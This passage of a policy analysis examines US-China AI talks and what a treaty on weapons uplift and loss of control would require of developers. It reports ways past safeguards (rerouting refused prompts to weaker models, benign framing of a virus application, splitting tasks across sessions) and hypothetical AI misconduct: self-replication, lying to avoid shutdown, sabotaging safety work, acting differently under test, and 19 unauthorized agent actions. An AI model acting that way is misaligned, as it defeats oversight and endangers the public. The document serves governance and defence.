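Press reports and official summaries of the 2026 talks cover tariffs, chips, Taiwan and AI incidents, but don't appear to mention censorship or surveillance. Short summaries leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence of what the officials said in private, but it suggests that neither government tied progress on AI to how the other treats speech.

The most likely exception is the American complaint in Geneva about Chinese misuse of AI. American officials had often criticized China's use of AI to monitor Uyghurs, and may have meant this. They could equally have meant cyberattacks or military uses, since the published sentence gives no details.

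Political content could still enter the talks through an apparently shared problem. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), a security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes, along with watermarks that work in both countries. Xiao lists these with fraud, under misuse by terrorists and criminals. An American official might readily agree to act against a faked video of a bank manager, but a watermark that records who made a video would also help the police find somebody who made fun of a party leader. If the negotiators want to keep content out, they will have to reject some proposals that sound harmless.

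### Chips, copied models and Taiwan

Three other disputes put more visible pressure on the talks, and the oldest is over chips. Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip export controls in Beijing in May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Washington had by then eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, and that China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November.

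On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI risks. Outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions delayed the round planned for November 27.

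The second dispute is over whether Chinese developers copied American systems through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. American officials and companies argued about this after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao also writes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it.

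This dispute bears more directly on the subject of the talks than tariffs do. A company that fears copying will be reluctant to show anyone how its model works, and one that suspects a backdoor will not want to run the other country's testing software. Even if negotiators keep accusations of theft off the agenda, companies may still refuse to give them the information they need.

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. Trump replied that he did not support Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese account. Beijing had suspended other talks over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, and nothing published about the AI dialogue would prevent Beijing from suspending it too.

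### The trade channel

Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so the AI talks have no separate channel. This has some advantages. The two men have their presidents' attention and have to meet anyway. Both governments also want to keep trading, which gives them a reason not to walk out over a minor disagreement about AI. In the repeated game, linking a weak risk agreement to a profitable trade deal was enough to keep the risk agreement from collapsing.

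Trade talks between the two governments have continued through at least one dispute. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* describes the first meeting of a farm working group in Beijing on November 23 and 24, around the time Trump was threatening new tariffs of up to 20 percent on China and other economies.

But there is a serious risk that the AI dialogue will end without either government deciding to end it. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and if it collapsed, He and Bessent might stop meeting. No text makes AI cooperation depend on tariffs, so this is not enforcement linkage in Vaaßen's sense, but the effect would be similar because the trade and AI talks both need the same people to keep meeting.

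The arrangement also makes it tempting to trade chips for safety promises. Such a trade could in theory benefit both sides, like the offsetting exchanges that Tollison and Willett described, but it would be hard to match the value of the promises to that of the chips. Washington can count the chips it ships, and Beijing can use them at once, while the quality of a company's safety work is hard to judge from another country. A promise to run a test that foreigners can repeat would be easier to assess than a promise to take safety seriously.

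The governments could reduce these risks cheaply by giving the incident channel its own staff and letting technical officials keep meeting when ministers do not. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which wouldn't require a new institution.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. Seven of them were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six worked in Track II dialogues or AI safety.

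Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but the former officials expected much less from talks. They rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: models that could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. This supports putting weapons uplift first in a narrow agreement. But the former officials did not give weapons uplift better than even odds, so its high rank must come partly from its value and the other group's optimism. Loss of control and self-replication were not among the top four.

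The poll is too small to settle much. With only seven former officials, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would raise the group's average by 0.57 points. Kimmel also found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. The officials were all American, so their ratings show what Americans who have dealt with Beijing think it would accept. Their pessimism is still informative because they have seen many such talks fail, while the Track II participants mostly talk to people who have chosen to cooperate.

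### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help both countries do this better and show each what the other was doing. The proposal is close to what Oye calls Harmony.

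Officials would share information about new threats and about ways of testing whether a model can design a pathogen or evade human control. Some tests can also teach people how to build the dangerous ability. When direct technical exchange looked too risky, officials could discuss general approaches to testing instead. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even if an adversary adopted it. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has a way to measure "25 percent safer", so officials would have to judge each technique separately.

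Sheehan argues that experts can often tell from a conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and that this is useful evidence of what they might do. He does not ask either government to trust the other. His argument seems right if the participants know the subject. Making such judgments would have been difficult in Geneva, where one side sent technical experts and the other sent diplomats, and it may be difficult in a dialogue led by a finance minister and a vice premier responsible for trade.

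Technical detail would also help clarify which of the two meanings of *anquan* a speaker intends. If a Chinese official says that regulators test every chatbot for safety, an American can ask which questions about pathogens they use, and a company that tests only for political content would have no good answer.

Parallel safety would be easy to separate from political content, because neither government would have to approve the other's laws. Sheehan says the United States should not copy China's AI rules, but he thinks it could learn from how China registers and tests models. However, the plan gives neither government a way to make the other do its part. A company that skips a weapons test to release its model sooner gets most of the benefit, while people in both countries share the danger. Self-interest may therefore lead to less testing than both governments would want. Sheehan treats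 binding agreements as a possible bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

He also opposes trading chips for safety. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government making that effort only as a concession would do it badly. If chips were all Chinese officials wanted, he thinks the Americans should leave the talks.

### Chinese proposals for limited cooperation

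Chinese specialists have made proposals similar in scope. Around the May summit, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended work on particular shared risks, including exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima sentence by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules for AI in nuclear command systems, where he thought a total ban was unrealistic. AI Safety in China summarizes these views and notes that they are not official policy.

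Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed a limited list of topics that included cyberattacks, loss of control, protection of critical infrastructure and incident reporting. She attached two conditions. China would not let the United States alone define the standards for assessing Chinese systems, and security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. A narrow agreement could meet the first condition by having both countries write the tests. The second is harder to meet, because a serious rule against models that help people build weapons would sometimes have to delay or prevent the release of an open-weight model.

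Gilad Abiri argued in *Caixin* on November 24 that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. A week later, even a combative commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, named model safety testing and cybercrime as feasible places to start.

Slowing development has less support in China. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. But he accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. An agreement on loss of control therefore remains possible, as long as it doesn't look like an attempt to slow Chinese companies in general.

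### Objections to the talks

American hawks suspect that Beijing wants talks without results. Long negotiations preserve the existing situation, and a meeting lets a government look responsible while giving up little. Kimmel accepts that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. Delay would do real harm if Washington postponed its own safety rules until China agreed to match them. Under Sheehan's approach, Washington would not have to wait, so a fruitless meeting would mainly waste the attending officials' time.

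Past promises give hawks a better argument. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. FireEye, an American security company, did report fewer Chinese intrusions in 2016, but the decline had begun before the agreement. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by leaving out motives and requiring acts that others can check, such as running a specified test before release.

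The same critics point to Chinese copying of American models, the spread of open-weight models and the political values built into Chinese chatbots. These complaints may all be fair, but they lead to different policies. Washington can punish copying through trade law and compete with Chinese chatbots by offering better ones, without giving up talks on pathogens. The spread of open-weight models is, if anything, a reason to hold such talks.

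On the day Bessent announced the military understanding, he also said that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. A technical lead may help Americans defend their networks, but it would not make a Chinese company test whether its next model helps people build weapons.

Hawks also worry about ambiguous words such as *anquan*. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase that Kimmel warns could also mean protecting a country's own technology. The September documents did not raise this problem because they contained little detail. Once officials try to define a reportable incident, they will have to decide whether the definition covers a chatbot insulting the Communist Party as well as one escaping its test environment.

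## What an agreement on weapons uplift would require of developers

Weapons uplift is probably the easiest of the three hazards to turn into duties for companies. Kimmel thinks the weapons topics ranked well in the expert poll because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop AI models from helping people build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, they could ask developers to do six things, each of which at least a few companies already do.

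| Duty | Touches speech | Touches surveillance | How the other government could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | No | No | Repeat the test |
| Refuse listed requests | Yes, if the list grows | No | Send such requests |
| Filter outputs | Yes | Yes, if the company stores what it blocks | Send such requests |
| Check users' identity | Indirectly, because people say less under their own names | Yes | Ask for restricted help from an unverified account |
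| Monitor and report accounts | Yes | Yes | Plant test accounts |
| Limit open-weight releases | Somewhat | No | Download the model |

### Testing before release

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the most dangerous abilities of their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese company. The policies set thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and describe what the company will do if a model reaches them.

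Chinese developers publish few safety test results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review of 857 models from nine Chinese companies by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. The review found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The companies may test in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American firms, so the count doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

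Chinese institutes already run such tests, but outsiders can't always use the results. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the state-backed institute CAICT found high risks in Chinese models but published most of its results without naming the models.

A treaty could take many of its testing requirements from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers who sign the code test a model before putting it on the market, and their testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the likely attackers. The developers send a report to the EU's AI Office and release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. A treaty would need firmer limits, because the code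 lets each company define acceptable risk. The two governments could name the abilities that trigger safeguards, such as helping someone repair a failed step in growing a dangerous virus.

Testers would also have to connect the model to other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that AI agents may increasingly run several specialized biological programs across a whole project, from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory. A model that does badly on a written biology exam might still do dangerous work with those programs.

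To check the results, each government would need to know how the other's laboratories got them. Two laboratories can score the same model differently if one gives it better tools or more time. NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to agree on terms and on what a biological test report should contain at minimum. Its conventions will be voluntary, but a treaty could adopt them. A Chinese report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, also proposes shared testing platforms and joint restrictions on AI in weapons-related fields, according to Concordia AI.

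It is less clear which officials would do the checking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know how to test models are often not the people with authority. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether to release them.

Testing is the one duty that involves neither restricting speech nor surveillance. Testers write their own questions, so they don't need to see what the public has asked, and a test score doesn't limit what anyone may say.

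### Whether the tests would teach weapon-making

A good test of weapons uplift contains information about making weapons. A reader could learn from the questions which steps specialists consider difficult, and from the answer key how to get past them. Even a score could do harm if a terrorist used it to find out which downloadable model was best at virology. Sharing such tests with a rival government would give more people access to them, and that government might have a secret weapons program.

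This is a strong reason to keep the questions secret but only a weak one to avoid testing. The EU chapter accepts "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers replace a secret task with a safer one that needs similar skills. It also requires companies to give the regulator at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. A treaty should require such samples to stay in the country that ran the test.

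The two governments could divide the work to reduce the danger further. Each would measure the ability of its own companies' models with the safeguards off, using questions it never shares. The other government would test only the public version, by sending it dangerous requests and counting the refusals. A tester learns nothing about weapons from a refusal. If the model answers, the tester receives something dangerous, but a government able to write such requests probably employs people who already know the answers.

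The drawback is that neither government could confirm the other's measurement of raw ability unless the model was open-weight. Beijing could claim that a closed model was too weak at biology to need safeguards, and Washington would have to trust that claim. The treaty could avoid this problem by requiring safeguards on every model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, whatever its score. Some harmless models would then have unnecessary safeguards, but that seems acceptable if it lets the governments avoid exchanging the questions.

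### Refusals and filters

Anthropic's newer models refuse more than its older ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models could do little to help experts, so their safeguards mainly kept novices from recreating known biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biological questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

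Some Chinese developers have recently reduced a model's hacking ability before releasing it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did this with its Hy4 model and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects the "bio ability" of models to reach a harmful level soon. Developers could then reduce that ability too, by leaving material on enhancing pathogens out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing such material a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says no method eliminates the risk.

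A treaty could list the kinds of help that every model must refuse, and foreign testers could check by making many such requests. If a model refuses n requests in a row, and the requests are a fair sample of what people would try, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Chinese testers draw 300 questions for their refusal test, which could therefore show, at best, a failure rate below 1 percent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 refusals in a row. Attackers repeat whatever works, so specialists would also have to look for weaknesses.

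Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to use Claude, and it bans accounts that get around this rule. A Chinese official who tested Claude's refusals from Beijing would look like someone breaking the rule, so the treaty would have to provide registered accounts for testers.

The EU chapter also asks companies to list every topic on which a model should refuse instructions. A treaty should ask only for the topics related to weapons. Otherwise a Chinese company would have to tell Washington which political topics its model should refuse, and the two governments would soon be arguing about Taiwan.

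Output filters add a second layer of protection. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, alongside offline monitoring, access controls and security for the model's parameters. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that in May 2026 one of these classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The article also describes an application for work on orthopoxviruses that got through because it presented the research as a way to weaken the virus. Claude prepared that whole application in about an hour.

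The chikungunya request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent prompts rejected by Claude to other models with weaker safeguards. This is a good practical argument for an agreement, since one company's filter achieves little if a user can get the same help from a competitor. The same problem exists across borders, since an American company's filter doesn't stop a user from getting help from a Chinese model, or vice versa.

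Drafters could limit the agreement's effect on speech and surveillance by requiring companies to run the weapons filter separately from any political filter and to delete most blocked requests quickly. Foreign testers could then check whether the weapons filter blocks political content by sending it essays on labor unions or Tibet. If it blocked them, someone would have extended it beyond weapons.

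### Identity checks and account monitoring

Refusing every question about dangerous viruses would also deny help to vaccine researchers, so developers want to know who is asking. Anthropic recommends trusted-user programs that verify researchers' identities and the legitimacy of their work, and the EU chapter mentions limiting access to vetted users. China already requires online services to register people under their real names. A treaty could set a narrower rule, requiring identity checks only for people who want help that the model would otherwise refuse and letting everyone else stay anonymous.

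Identity checks are easy to evade. The operator behind the chikungunya request returned under new identities after Anthropic banned its accounts. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that an anonymous reseller ran for more than a dozen customers. A treaty could therefore hold resellers to the same rules as developers.

Governments would also disagree about whom to trust. The five biological cases Anthropic described involved working scientists, and the company said it couldn't assert that they meant harm. Four of the cases had links to a military institute, a state-associated laboratory or a public research program. If each government vouched for its own scientists, it could approve the staff of a secret weapons program. If American companies decided whom to approve, they might refuse Chinese scientists because of where they work, although most of the roughly 35 research efforts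 Anthropic found in a review of institutions in "adversarial states" were civilian. Beijing would probably accept only the first arrangement, which would protect against terrorists much better than against governments.

Account monitoring looks for users who spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions, so that no single message shows what they are doing. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and divided the work among sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu.

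Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, surveillance and influence operations. CBS News reports that Anthropic found three accounts aligned with a Chinese municipal security service, which used Claude for surveillance and repression abroad. Monitoring helped dissidents in that case, but a company that can search months of conversations to find a police officer profiling activists could find the activists in the same way. Chinese companies already suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, including political material.

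Even honest monitoring would flag many innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are trying to build a weapon, and its monitoring system catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. If the company reported every alarm, the police would receive the names of 99 people trying to build a weapon and about 100,000 innocent people. A treaty should therefore require trained staff to review alarms before reporting anyone, and should limit reports to the listed weapons.

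Companies would report dangerous users to their own government, which could warn the other government about an immediate danger without routinely handing over names. A neutral laboratory could test a company's monitoring by opening accounts that imitate a weapon builder and seeing whether the company reacts. These tests would show whether the company catches dangerous users, but nobody outside could tell whom else it was watching. Monitoring is therefore the duty most open to abuse and the hardest to check, so negotiators should drop it first if they have to drop something.

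### Limits on open-weight releases

Filters and account checks don't apply to downloaded models, so a treaty could require developers to test open-weight models as an attacker would use them, retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. If the retrained model could materially help with a listed weapon, the developer would have to remove that ability before releasing the weights or keep the weights private.

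Chinese companies have begun to hold some models back. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its parameters, and that Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing it. In October 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft concerns hacking and military advantage more than biology, but a government willing to restrict dangerous abilities in those areas for its own reasons may also accept limits on biological ones.

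Beijing also has reasons to resist limits on open models. Open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Xi again praised open source at a Shanghai conference in July. Chinese developers there said they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A limit that applied only above an agreed threshold for weapons uplift would not affect most of this business.

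The restriction on publishing models is the easiest duty to check, since anyone can see that a company has published a model, download it and test it. It affects speech in a limited way. People can retrain a downloaded model to answer questions its developer censored, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, and a government might use weapons as an excuse to stop such releases. American courts have not settled whether publishing a model's parameters is protected speech. A rule tied to a measured ability would be easier to defend in court than a general power to forbid publication.

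### A sample clause

A clause that keeps these duties away from politics could combine a closed list of weapons, a carve-out for political speech and a ban on using the agreement to justify other monitoring:

Under an agreement on weapons uplift, each party would require developers to test covered models for the ability to give material help with a listed weapon, and to prevent released models from giving that help. The list would cover biological agents and toxins for hostile use, toxic chemicals for hostile use, nuclear explosives, and devices that spread radioactive material to cause harm. Only a further agreement between the parties could add to it. Material help would mean instructions, designs or corrections that make a person materially more able to complete a step named in a confidential annex, whatever purpose the person gives. The agreement would neither require nor authorize limits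 on political, historical, religious or journalistic expression, which would remain subject to each party's own law, but material help would be covered wherever it appeared. No party could cite the agreement to justify collecting, keeping or sharing information about users, except to prevent material help with a listed weapon.

The list leaves out some dangerous things, including the Yemeni group's rocket software and advice on ordinary explosives, which terrorists are more likely to use than a virus. But both governments build missiles and would not promise to keep AI away from them, and a vague term such as "extremist weapons" could be used to justify censorship.

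The clause's main weakness is its confidential annex, which keeps the dangerous steps secret but also prevents citizens from checking what it contains. Both governments would hold the same copy, so neither could add a political subject without the other knowing. They could still agree to add one, which is unlikely between Washington and Beijing but easier to imagine if governments with similar views on censorship adopted a similar agreement.

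Suppose a user asks how to fix a step that keeps failing when growing a virus. If the annex names the step, paragraph 3 covers the answer and the model must refuse, even if the user claims to be developing a vaccine. A real vaccine researcher would have to apply for vetted access, which could take days or weeks. The orthopoxvirus application shows why the clause applies regardless of stated purpose, since research on weakening a virus can also reveal what makes it dangerous.

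A second user asks for a history of the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin. The model can explain who the attackers were, what they believed, how many people they hurt and how the police responded, and it can mention that the sarin was impure. If the user then asks what mistakes the group made in producing it and how to avoid them, an answer would be a correction under paragraph 3. A filter triggered by the word "sarin" would block both questions, so testers should include historical questions and count wrongful refusals as failures.

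The third user wants a leaflet that accuses officials of hiding an accident at a virus laboratory and invites people to a protest. Paragraph 3 does not cover this, although the word "virus" might set off a badly made filter. If the leaflet included instructions for growing the virus, the model would have to leave them out but could write the rest. Under paragraph 5, a company that flagged the request by mistake could not cite the agreement as its reason for giving the user's name to the police.

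In Shanghai the model would probably refuse the leaflet anyway, because paragraph 4 leaves political speech to Chinese law. The police could also demand the user's records under that law. The clause would do more to keep the agreement from being used for censorship than to protect the user, and no court could enforce even that protection against Beijing. If Washington found that China had used the agreement against protesters, it could stop sharing filters and warnings while keeping the testing duty, which protects Americans too.

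### The EU code and xAI's partial signature

The EU's code of practice shows that companies can accept one group of duties without the others. It has three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On July 31, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety* reports that xAI complained that other parts of the AI Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The EU accepted the partial signature.

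The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that, despite this separation, xAI still has to comply with the law on transparency and copyright and must show its compliance by other means. The dispute also had little to do with political speech, so it doesn't show that governments could separate speech from weapons safety as easily. Censorship and weapons filtering share many tools, unlike copyright and weapons testing, which share few.

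Signing the code is a poor guide to how well a company carries out its duties. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral came last although it had signed the whole code. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth although it is not on the Commission's list of signatories. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list either. The index grades much more than weapons safeguards, but its results suggest that a treaty should rely on tests that outsiders can repeat.

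### Why "harmful manipulation" is a borderline subject

The chapter that xAI signed covers more than an agreement on weapons uplift alone would. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

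A model could endanger people by holding thousands of private conversations at once, learning what each person fears and lying to each of them differently. Anthropic removed three Iranian state-aligned accounts that were using Claude for influence campaigns, which included disguising posts as the work of independent news sources. Specialists in China and Europe already study this ability to manipulate people. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for "persuasion and manipulation" in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

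The European definition of harmful manipulation is a problem because it depends on what happens to people's beliefs. A chemist can examine a finished weapons protocol whatever they think of the government, but whether somebody's beliefs have become "distorted" depends on what the judge takes to be true. European regulators have elections and fundamental rights in mind, but Chinese regulators could apply the same words to a chatbot that persuades many people in Shanghai that they should have elections. Even the companies and officials who have accepted the definition find it hard to apply. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the code's signatories were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios at their task force's third meeting.

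It would be safer to leave manipulation out of the duties on weapons uplift and cover specific acts elsewhere. If a model lies to an engineer to avoid being shut down, for example, the two governments can treat it as a loss of control without deciding what the public should believe. Negotiators could instead cover only deception, such as false identities, which would not restrict an honest argument for elections. But officials would still have to decide which statements were deceptive, and the duty could also apply to anonymous dissidents, who hide their identities.

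## What an agreement on loss of control and self-replication would require of developers

A developer can test whether its model would copy itself to another computer, secure the model's files, and rehearse shutting the model down without reading users' messages or taking a position on political questions. Loss of control and self-replication therefore look easier to separate from political content than weapons uplift, where the main duty is to refuse some users' requests. This is mostly true of systems that a company runs inside its own laboratory, but less so of agents that work in customers' mailboxes and files, because a record of what the agent did also shows what the customer was doing.

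### The Beijing red lines and later versions

Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on a list of these hazards that leaves political speech out. They wrote it in Beijing in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. The 24 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

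- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these lines.

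The last item is much narrower than "harmful manipulation" in the EU code, because it covers only what a model leads its designers and regulators to believe about its dangerous behavior. The item on power and influence is looser, since a chatbot that persuades many voters has in a sense gained influence. A treaty could instead name specific acts, such as acquiring computers, money or passwords without permission.

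The scientists' ban on self-improvement also needs to specify how much human assistance is enough. The ban includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would apply to a company whose agents help write its next model. An engineer at that company who approved a hundred changes without reading them would be providing little assistance.

The scientists met again in Venice that September and proposed duties for developers based on the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks developers of the most capable models to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that a system will not cross a red line, and to open it to independent audit. It also asks states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation distinct from their rivalry over capabilities, which is a form of issue separation. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the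 signatories called for red lines on behavior that outsiders can verify. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), they warned that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

Other groups have since drawn up broader lists. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments for "clear and verifiable" limits and warns of human rights violations. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records seven subjects that participants raised, but did not fully agree on, at a meeting in Athens, including large-scale manipulation and "human rights & justice". These lists may describe the dangers of AI more completely, but the Beijing list is a better basis for a treaty that China might sign, since Xi told Biden in Lima that human rights were one of his own red lines.

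These statements show that Chinese and Western specialists can describe loss of control in the same words, which is harder to show for "safety" in general. None of the statements binds a government or a company.

### Duties inside the laboratory

| Duty | What the company would do | What it would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Test for self-replication and unauthorized action | Run agents in a sealed network that offers them ways to misbehave | Method, number of runs and failures |
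| Store weights securely | Restrict which people and programs can copy the model | That its controls passed an audit, but not how they work |
| Limit internal use | Require a person's approval for listed actions by agents | A confidential summary of risks to its own government |
| Rehearse shutdown | Stop a test agent at a moment that somebody else chooses | Time taken and anything it missed |
| Report incidents | Send a short notice, then a fuller account | Facts that help others find and stop the system |

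To test for self-replication, engineers can build a sealed imitation of the internet in which an AI agent can reach a rented server and a copy of its own files. They give the agent a long task, tell it that it will soon be switched off, and record whether it copies the files, starts the copy and keeps it running. They can score each stage separately and treat a model that completes two of the three as a warning. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework already covers self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between systems.

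Dong (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorized actions in controlled tests of agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Dong notes that the actions caused no known harm.

Tests of this kind can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something unauthorized in one out of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day would have about 100 such events daily. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A good result is therefore a reason to release a model only with other protections in place.

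A model cannot copy itself without its weights, the trained parameters, so developers would need to store them securely. A company would limit who can read the weights, log each attempt to copy them, and cap the rate at which data can leave the servers that hold them. If the weights fill one terabyte and the cap is one megabyte per second, a full copy takes more than 11 days to leave, which gives staff time to notice. The same controls obstruct foreign spies. Each government would welcome that protection for its own companies, although its intelligence service may prefer weaker security at the other country's companies.

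A duty to secure stored weights would not stop an open-weight model from replicating, because an agent built on one could download a fresh copy from a public website. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models, so the duty would fall more heavily on the United States. Negotiators could even this out by requiring a stricter self-replication test before a company publishes weights, since nobody can recall them afterward.

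Limits on internal use cover the months before release, when a company may already be using its newest model to write code and run experiments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents used this way might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorized copy of themselves on the developer's own servers. A rogue employee could use them to do the same. A reasonable rule would let agents write code but require a person to approve the start of any large training run and any change to safety tests or access permissions.

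California's law on advanced models, SB 53, already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The text of the law on Counsel Stack provides a confidential way to submit summaries of these assessments. A treaty would need at least as much confidentiality, because a summary could reveal how far a company has automated its research, which a rival government would want to know. Each government could promise to collect summaries from its own companies without exchanging them.

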